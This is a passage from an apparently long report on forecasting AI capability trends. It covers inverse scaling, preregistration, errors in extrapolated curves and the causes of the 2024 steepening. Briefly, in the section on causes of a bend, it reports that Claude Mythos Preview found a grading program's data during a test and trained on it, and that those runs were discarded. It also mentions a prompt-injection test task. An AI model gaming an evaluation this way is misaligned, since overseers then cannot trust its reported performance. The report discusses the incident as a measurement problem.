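Here d is the probability that the model can do the distractor task. If it can't, it guesses. If it can, q is the probability that it ignores the distractor and answers the real question correctly.

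| Model | d | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0 | 45% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% |

Both abilities improve at every step, but the score falls before it rises. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally.

The largest model isn't always the best on a U-shaped curve. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks Wei and colleagues counted as U-shaped, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Performance rose at the right-hand end of the curve but fell from one end to the other. A prediction that "performance will fall with scale" could therefore be judged right or wrong on the same four points, depending on which change is measured.

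Hindsight Neglect reversed more completely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy falling across three GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5, then jumping to 100 percent for GPT-4. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's training compute, and McKenzie and colleagues doubted whether it belonged to the same series as the earlier models. The reversal is therefore between products, and changes other than scale may explain some of it. GPT-4 still did poorly on Memo Trap, a winning task in which the model has to give a famous quotation a new ending.

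Trends can also reverse for the worse. One prize task tested prompt injection, where the text given to a model contains an instruction it should ignore. Performance on this task rose with scale and then fell.

A predicted direction needs a stated range of scale. The prediction "Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect will fall between 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 operations" was correct for several model series, but without the range it was wrong. The prediction also needs to specify the prompt, because when Wei and colleagues added one solved example to it, the curves for the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

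### Longer reasoning and lower scores

The same question arises for test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A reasoning model uses more of it when it writes more tokens before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100 percent with little reasoning and about 85 to 90 percent with much more.

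Gema and colleagues used an explicit rule to classify the direction of each accuracy curve. They called a trend positive or inverse only if accuracy changed by more than 2 percent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. They called a trend flat if the change was smaller, and noisy if the change was larger but the intervals overlapped.

Even with this rule, the direction of the curve depended on how they varied reasoning length. In one design, they asked the model to reason for longer or more briefly. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini improved with longer reasoning in the first design and got worse in the second. One possible reason is that a mistake during reasoning can make an answer both longer and wrong, so the longest of the five answers may be long because the model made a mistake.

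Inverse scaling on one axis also doesn't imply inverse scaling on another. Larger models had done worse on the tasks from the 2022 contest, but reasoning models' performance on those tasks declined little when they reasoned for longer.

Later studies have found similar declines. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rises with the length of reasoning up to a point and then falls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports no benefit on questions that depend on factual knowledge. For model size, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks in image-and-text benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four model families. A search through many subtasks will find some declines by chance, so the agreement between families matters more than the number of subtasks.

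Several of these declines were not permanent. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds inverse scaling on 7.7 percent of the problems in standard benchmarks and attributes it to large models' overlong answers. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy fell with longer reasoning at first, but rose with it after a different kind of training.

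"More test-time compute" is also too vague as an axis label. A model can use extra compute to extend one line of reasoning, to produce many answers and take a vote, or to search among partial answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that results are hard to compare unless researchers report which method they used.

### Why a sign is a weak prediction

A prediction with a stated range can still be too easy to satisfy. The psychologist Paul Meehl explained why in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), starting from the fact that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school students, 91 percent of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship.

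With enough data, researchers will nearly always find a difference in one direction or the other. A worthless theory that picks a direction at random will be right half the time, so better data raise its chance of a significant result in the predicted direction toward 50 percent. Meehl compared this to a theory of meteorology that correctly predicts rain on April 17 in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

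Physicists usually predict a number or the form of a curve. More precise measurements then make the test harder to pass, because fewer results count as a match.

Suppose one theory predicts only that larger models are more persuasive, while another predicts an increase of 1.3 to 1.9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the true increase is 0.1 points, a small study will probably detect nothing. A study with a margin of error of 0.05 points will confirm the first theory and refute the second.

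For AI benchmarks, correctly predicting a rise is even weaker evidence than Meehl's coin toss, because most scores rise with scale. If 85 percent of tasks improve anyway, a correct prediction from a theory that guarantees improvement has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Predicting a decline is riskier. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* notes that BIG-Bench had inverse scaling on 12 of 204 tasks, about 6 percent. If a theory gave a decline a 90 percent chance on a typical task and the decline occurred, the ratio would be about 15. It would be lower for the contest entries, since their designers chose tasks they expected to mislead large models.

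In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, a reply to Meehl, Serlin and Lapsley argued that researchers should decide in advance how close a result must be to the prediction to count as a success. They called this the "good-enough principle." For a scaling curve, that means stating in advance the smallest difference that counts, because with a large enough test, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

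### Predictions made after the results

Hypothesizing after the results are known means forming a hypothesis from the data and then presenting it as if it came first. The hypothesis may be true, but researchers can't test it with the same data that they used to form it. If they check a curve's sign, curvature and position, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one "effect" where there is none.

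Meehl described a related habit of explaining away failed predictions. In AI research, someone who doesn't see the improvement they expected can blame the prompt or the training settings. That explanation may be right, but if it is always available, no result can count against the theory.

At the 5 percent level, a two-sided test requires a slope to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A one-sided test requires only 1.645, but in the predicted direction. A slope 1.8 standard errors from zero in that direction is therefore significant only in the one-sided test. Researchers who choose the direction after seeing the slope will get a false positive 10 percent of the time when the true slope is zero. A one-sided test is fair only if they recorded the direction beforehand and will treat even a large effect in the opposite direction as a failed prediction. Such an effect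 is usually worth reporting, so a two-sided test is generally better.

Preregistration is a dated public record of a prediction and its analysis plan, made before the researchers see the data. It offers limited protection for AI models that are already public, because anyone can run the model first and register afterward. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis now and running it on the first suitable model that a company releases later.

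They tested the idea with 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on tasks where the correct finding was no effect. On March 25, 2026, they registered the plan and the rules for choosing the next model, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, but only one of them did on Grok 4.20. The same approach suits frontier curves because new models arrive every few weeks.

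### What recent studies fixed in advance

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered that they would fit one straight line, relating persuasion to the logarithm of compute, to all their models together. The slope depended on which models were included. It was 1.83 points for models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but 0.32 (interval −1.18 to 1.85) for models that companies had trained by their own methods. Without the preregistration, readers could suspect the researchers of choosing whichever slope they preferred.

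Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered a reference value for a slope. The study models the effort needed to bring an AI model up to a fixed safety standard as

B = a·N^α

where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size, so scaling helps. If α is above 1, the work piles up. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the effort. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, α was 0.89, and the decision rule left the result undetermined. An additional check, which Canale labeled exploratory, weakened the first finding: the slope rose toward 1 among the largest models. The registered answer holds for the whole range of sizes, but may not hold beyond it.

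A registered rule can also be too strict. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, required one effect to be significant in the same direction in all nine cells of a grid of training conditions. If each test had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect and the tests were independent, all nine would detect it only 39 percent of the time.

An exact number is the riskiest kind of prediction. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models that exchange messages, predicted a transition at 0.435 ± 0.03. The researchers recorded this prediction in a time-stamped file before collecting the group data, but they kept the file in their own project records instead of an outside registry, so readers have to trust them about the date.

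Other studies disclose how far they departed from the ideal. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered on a public site with four hypotheses and a named statistical test, and the registration disclosed that the researchers had already seen one model's scores on two benchmarks. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, lists its registered analyses next to those it ran. The plan was to exclude empty answers, but the final analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. Readers can see how much this change mattered only because the plan was on record. Under the original rule, five of the six models met the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 did not.

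A plan also has to name the exact score, because an average can hide a part that moves in the opposite direction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, rated models' emotional support on several ten-point scales. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the rating for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average of nine ratings fell by only 0.32. Huang and colleagues list the hypotheses they describe as preregistered and report every test result, including the failures.

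### The case for exploration

Critics of preregistration object that much of what researchers learn is unexpected. Wei and colleagues discovered U-shaped curves by running a larger model on old tasks, then proposed distractor tasks to explain them. A researcher who looked only at the registered outcome might miss a result like this.

Preregistration still allows exploration, but it separates predictions from discoveries so readers can tell them apart. A discovery can then become a prediction about new data. For example, someone who believes in the distractor explanation could write a new task, name the distractor, and register the range of compute in which accuracy should fall and the range in which it should recover.

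Plans can contain mistakes, and sticking to a bad one would waste the data. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a file before testing three frontier models. If they find a flaw later, they can report a better analysis, but they leave the file unchanged so that readers can compare the new analysis with the original.

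### A specification for one curve

Suppose a forecaster claims in December 2026 that AI progress will speed up in 2027. The table turns this into a prediction about the ECI, with the rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models as the reference trend.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Models | Models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind release in 2027 and that score higher than every earlier model. If one developer sets two records within 30 days, only the higher one counts. |
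| Horizontal axis | Public release date |
| Vertical axis | ECI points from Epoch AI's list on January 31, 2028, stretched and shifted so that o1-mini stays at 136.6 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 |
| Range | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Sign | Rising |
| Curvature | Steeper from January 1, 2027, than the earlier 14 points a year |
| Position | No prediction. A one-time jump above the old line doesn't count. |
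| Smallest difference that counts | A slope ratio of 1.5, which means 21 points a year |
| Analysis rule | Fit a straight line to the 2027 records, with its starting height left free, and calculate a 90 percent interval for the slope. The claim succeeds if the whole interval is above 21. |
| Refuting result | The whole interval is below 21. |
| Undecided | The interval includes 21, or there are fewer than six records. |

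Predicting that the curve will rise earns the forecaster no credit, because a curve made only of record scores can't fall. The forecast could be wrong about how fast it rises. The forecaster also has to fix the scores of two old models, because the ECI's units are arbitrary and a new edition could otherwise stretch the scale and make progress look faster.

The forecaster should also check that the test can give a clear answer. Suppose ten evenly spaced records scatter around the line by 2 points. If the true rate doubles to 28 points a year, the claim has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding. If the rate stays at 14, the data have the same chance of refuting it. With only six records, both chances drop to about 77 percent.

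If the true rate were 18 points a year, progress would have accelerated, but a test with ten records would leave the claim undecided about 60 percent of the time and refute it in most other cases. A forecaster who thinks a rate of 18 should count as success has to lower the threshold before the first model of 2027 comes out, and will probably need more than a year of data to settle the claim.

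## How extrapolated curves have compared with later results

A benchmark curve extended past its last point is a forecast that others can check when the target date arrives or the larger model finishes training. The errors reported below are the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

### Why errors grow with distance

Even with the right kind of curve, forecasters make larger errors further ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how these errors grow for a random walk with drift. In this model, each step starts where the last one ended and adds a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A better training method acts like such a shock because later models usually keep it, but a lucky test score doesn't because the next model gains nothing from it.

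Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m steps and extends it τ steps ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the τ future shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m steps, so its variance is σ²/m, and repeating the same error over τ steps multiplies the variance by τ².

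Six steps ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 12σ² with 6 past steps and 7.5σ² with 24. The longer record removes most of the error from estimating the drift, but 6σ² remains no matter how long the record is. If the steps are changes in the logarithm of a time horizon and σ is half a doubling, a typical miss is a factor of 3.3 with 6 past steps, 2.6 with 24, and 2.3 with an unlimited record.

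Forecasters don't know σ either. If they estimate it from the same 6 steps, their squared errors will average 20 times the estimated σ² instead of 12 times. With 24 steps, the figure is 8.2 instead of 7.5. Error bars based on a short record are therefore too narrow unless forecasters widen them.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five annual changes and then forecast later costs, which gave them 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighboring years tended to have the same sign, and the predicted errors matched the data once the model allowed for this. The hindcasts had no significant bias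 up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though the data were sparse.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which suggests that AI progress may be harder to forecast. The test may also have been a little too easy, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. They report that changing the selection barely changed the basic results.

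### Forecasting large models from small ones

The best-known forecast over compute concerns GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI recorded the forecast before GPT-4 had finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law:

−(average log of the pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and the pass rate approaches 100 percent.

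OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. It did not give figures for the errors.

This was a real forecast and it was accurate, but the problems suited the method. The method needs a nonzero pass rate from every small model, so it works only for problems that all of them solve at least occasionally. It can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that every smaller one has failed, which is often what people most want to know.

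Average performance across many tasks is also easier to forecast than performance on a single task. David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench found that compute could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). Errors on different tasks partly cancel out in an average. If the errors on 100 tasks were independent and equally large, the error in their average would be a tenth as large as the error on a single task.

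In 2025, Lourie and colleagues found a simple trend on 39 percent of tasks, but even those trends might not hold in another laboratory. They showed that the trend depends partly on which text researchers use to measure a model's loss. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text, but one collection appeared much better than the other when loss was measured on computer code. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversations, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better.

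The test setup also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss but showed one in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues reused data from just two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods could make such forecasts more reliable. In their 2026 work, they add that the difficulty of tuning small models also affects benchmark forecasts, where it compounds over several stages of training and many tests.

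Forecasts become less reliable as they extrapolate across larger gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict the already known results of Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. The forecasts were useful if they included models within roughly a factor of 100 of that compute. When they included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's forecast covered a factor of 1,000, but on problems OpenAI had selected partly because their pass rates were measurable.

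Two papers from 2026 propose ways to get more information out of small models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a neural network that learns how scores tend to develop from the accuracy records of public models. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families not seen in training. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gives models hints of varying strength, so that small models can score above the floor on questions they would otherwise fail. It fits one curve to compute and hint strength together, then sets the hint to zero to predict how larger models will do without help. This could extend forecasts to the hard problems that OpenAI had to leave out, provided that solving a problem with a hint takes much the same ability as solving it alone.

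### Replacing compute with dates

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems in its sample, including all those from 2026. Forecasters use release dates instead.

For industries other than AI, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on how much of a product people have made with forecasts based on time alone. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate. In most cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

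Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 language models, repeatedly fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, or a single factor that summarizes results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

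| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release dates were more accurate than those based on compute when they used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. However, the test included few frontier models, and some of the periods it covered were only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

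### Benchmark scores forecast for a date

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU for the end of June 2022. They expected about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best score was about 50 percent. On MMLU they expected about 57 percent, and the language model Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent.

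Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI and expected rapid progress. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, which they made by extending a line relating release date to Elo rating and converting the ratings into scores.

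| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Survey median | Trend forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

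RE-Bench scores are relative to a human expert baseline of 1, and the outcome covers only five of its seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 model soon made the starting scores on two other benchmarks out of date, raising SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent and FrontierMath to 24 percent. People who answered after o3 had much less progress left to predict on both.

On SWE-bench Verified, the trend forecast was 6 points too high and the survey 7. On Cybench, the trend forecast was 16 points too low and the survey 20. The trend forecast did far worse on RE-Bench, largely because METR had collected the data behind it with little elicitation, meaning little effort on the tools, prompts and extra computation that help a model do its best. The forecast of 0.73 was therefore for a less well-equipped system than the one that scored 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues distinguished between low and high elicitation. Claude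 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in their simple setup and 62.2 percent in the best public one.

In the trend forecast, the most likely date for reaching a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI systems reached that score about a year before the most likely date. This was inside the interval, but the interval was so wide that almost any outcome would have fallen within it.

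The scenario *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The record was still below 85 percent at the end of the year.

A composite index avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't saturate as quickly as a single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests the scale behind the ECI with a hindcast from the fall of 2024. A straight line fitted to the earlier frontier models slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The researchers chose that starting point as the hardest case, because reasoning models had just arrived and set every record over the next year. A small error in a hard case is encouraging, but this was a single hindcast, made by people who already knew the results.

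In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that the highest ECI score would reach 169 by the end of the year, close to what the existing trend implied. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The forecast was 5 points too low, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

### Time-horizon forecasts

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought it plausible that AI systems would reach a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, shorter by a factor of 3.5. Eight hours was a fast scenario, not a central forecast, so missing it isn't an ordinary forecast error. The miss was still informative because it showed that progress had not been that fast. ryan_greenblatt lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent.

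The same post predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's updated tasks, that pace gives a time horizon of about 23 hours in November 2026. By then, the best models had time horizons of about a work week, or 40 hours, so the forecast appears too low by a factor of 1.7.

However, ryan_greenblatt made the forecast when METR still used its original tasks. Costa compared seven systems on both versions and found that a doubling on the original tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the updated ones. A doubling time of 170 days on the original tasks therefore becomes about 141 days on the updated ones, and the forecast rises to 34 hours, which removes most of the error. The conversion is uncertain because it relies on only seven systems, and METR changed its tasks again for the November measurements. Forecasters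 therefore need to name the version of the test when they predict a horizon, as Costa argues for AI forecasts in general.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up.

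Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That was half the January median forecast, but more than ten months of the year remained. On March 5, Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The November measurements, at about 40 hours, are 1.7 times the January median and less than half the March guess, with a month of the year left.

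An analyst who distrusted judgment and simply extended METR's trend would still have had to choose where the trend began. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes in November 2025. This is what another year of growth would have given at the three rates that METR published in January:

| Start of the trend | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 84 hours |

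The line from 2023 came closest to 40 hours, but nobody could have known that in January.

### Which way the errors lean

Most of the errors are negative, meaning AI progressed faster than people or trend lines predicted. Forecasts were too low for MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld, the ECI and time horizons in 2026. The survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The clearest exception is SWE-bench Verified, where the survey, the trend forecast and *AI 2027* were all too high.

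Those three errors are weak evidence of three separate mistakes, because everyone was predicting the same scores. One year of slow progress on one benchmark made all the forecasts too high, just as one year of fast progress on Cybench made them too low.

The starting level may also matter, though five benchmarks in one year are too few to establish a general rule. SWE-bench Verified was already at 72 percent after o3, and some forecasters expected it to saturate quickly because benchmarks often do once scores begin to climb. Cybench and OSWorld started much lower and rose further than expected. Epoch AI found from the written explanations for Cybench that some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend at all, and that others thought companies would hesitate to publish high cybersecurity scores.

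Forecasters can also overcorrect. ryan_greenblatt moved from a fast scenario that didn't happen to a forecast that was somewhat too slow, while Cotra moved from a forecast that was too low to one that currently looks too high. In the random-walk model, a surprising result shifts the starting point of the next forecast by the full size of the surprise, but it barely changes the estimated drift if the record is long. Someone who treats the whole surprise as a change in the rate of progress will overstate its effect more the further ahead they forecast.

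### Trend lines and judgment

These results don't show whether simple trends or expert judgment predict better. The trend forecast was closer than the survey by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 4 points on Cybench, but Pimpale and colleagues published it after many people had answered the survey and may have had newer information. Survey respondents did much better on RE-Bench, partly because they could allow for the weak elicitation in the earlier data. Cotra adjusted the long-run trend in the right direction, but not far enough.

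Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than other respondents, but the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate.

The same respondents forecast revenue much less accurately. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year but started from an outdated figure, so a simple extrapolation can fail because of its starting point as well as its growth rate.

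Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and expert opinion together. Experts can notice that a test has changed or that a new method has arrived, but their errors can persist. For example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nobody yet knows how persistent AI forecasters' errors are. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, and most of the forecasts scored here covered less than two years.

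## Explaining why a curve has steepened

A benchmark curve can show that progress sped up without showing why. Several things usually change at once in AI development, and any of them can raise scores. But a factor that grows at a steady rate can explain only a steady climb. If developers increased training compute fourfold every year both before and after 2024, something else must have caused the curve to steepen in 2024.

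### Rival causes and how to separate them

The table lists eight possible causes of a bend, each with an observation that would support it. The tools around a model, which researchers call a scaffold, are the software that lets it run programs, search files and check its work.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Compute began to grow faster shortly before the bend, and scores plotted against compute show no bend. |
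| A new training method | Only models trained with the method leave the old line. |
| More test-time compute | The gain shrinks when old and new models get the same number of tokens per question. |
| Better tools around the model | Old models gain about as much when they run in the new tools. |
| Training aimed at the test | The gain shrinks on unfamiliar tests of the same skill. |
| Leaked test items | The gain is larger on public items than on private or newly written ones. |
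| Changes in which models appear | The slope stays the same within each developer and size of model. |
| AI speeding up AI research | Research output rises first, by more than extra staff and chips can explain. |

Better tools can improve a benchmark result as much as a new model can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which an AI system has to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, made it 399 times as fast.

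Leaks can also happen during the test. On a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grading program used and trained on it. Anthropic checked the transcripts and threw out the runs where this happened. A gap between performance on public and private items suggests leaks but doesn't prove them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much shorter time horizon on METR's private tasks than on the full set, but a handful of unusual public tasks may account for the difference.

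A changing mix of models can steepen a curve even if no developer speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company has 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold. The total then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. A frontier curve can steepen in the same way when the lead passes to a developer that was always improving faster.

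### Training on the test task

A curve can steepen because developers trained newer models on material that resembles the benchmark, which is easy to confuse with better methods. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge a model, and they can add similar material to its training. For example, a model trained on many multiple-choice questions will do better on MMLU even if it has never seen a question from MMLU. This isn't cheating, but it can make a new model look more capable than an old one trained on less of this material.

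The study compared more than 50 models from before and after November 2023. At the same training compute, the newer models did better on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The gap largely disappeared after every model received the same additional training on material relevant to each test. Apparent jumps in ability also became more gradual as models received more of this training.

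In 2025, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt) extended the method to many more benchmarks. Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, but the rankings agreed much better once every model had been trained for each benchmark before being tested. This suggests that unequal preparation accounts for a good part of the usual disagreement.

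Both studies used models with public weights. Outsiders usually can't give closed commercial models the same extra practice, so they can't apply this correction to most models on a current frontier curve. The 2024 result also predates reasoning models, so it can't explain their rise. But it does show that a gap between generations can remain after controlling for compute even when it doesn't come from a general advance.

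### The bend of 2024

According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterward. The leading explanation is the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers used to create reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

In Epoch AI's data, companies released both reasoning and non-reasoning models for several months after September 2024, and the non-reasoning models continued to improve more slowly. A cause that affected all models, such as faster growth in computing budgets, should have sped up improvement in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because companies may have put their best people and most of their effort into reasoning models.

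Even if reasoning models caused the bend, there are at least two possible reasons. These models are trained differently, and they write many more tokens before they answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by limiting a reasoning model to the number of tokens an older model uses. This comparison can't be made from a frontier curve that includes only each model's best setting, as Anthropic's internal index does.

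Reinforcement learning also works best on problems whose answers a program can check, and most of METR's tasks and most mathematics benchmarks are of this kind. Some of the bend may therefore reflect training on the kind of problem that benchmarks contain. If time horizons began to grow faster at the start of 2024, reasoning models also arrived too late to be the whole cause, but the data are too sparse to date the bend that closely.

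*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. A developer that spends 1 percent of its compute on reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold only twice before it reaches the whole budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than expected, or the growth now had another cause.

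### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic began to track its own pace of progress with Claude Mythos Preview. It used AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index, with data from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a bend in the curve, the company kept only its models that had set a new high. It chose one of them as the breakpoint, fitted a straight line on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

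The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models served as the breakpoint. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope hardly changed, but the later one more than doubled because choosing Opus 4.6 left only two months between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview.

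A little arithmetic shows how one high score can produce such different ratios. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year. If progress left that line t years before the model's release, the slope ratio needed to reach its score is

1 + 5.8/(13.6·t)

The ratio is 3.6 if the change came two months earlier, 2.1 if four and a half months earlier, and 1.4 if a year earlier. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

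Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling of its pace, and gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would only show up in its successors.
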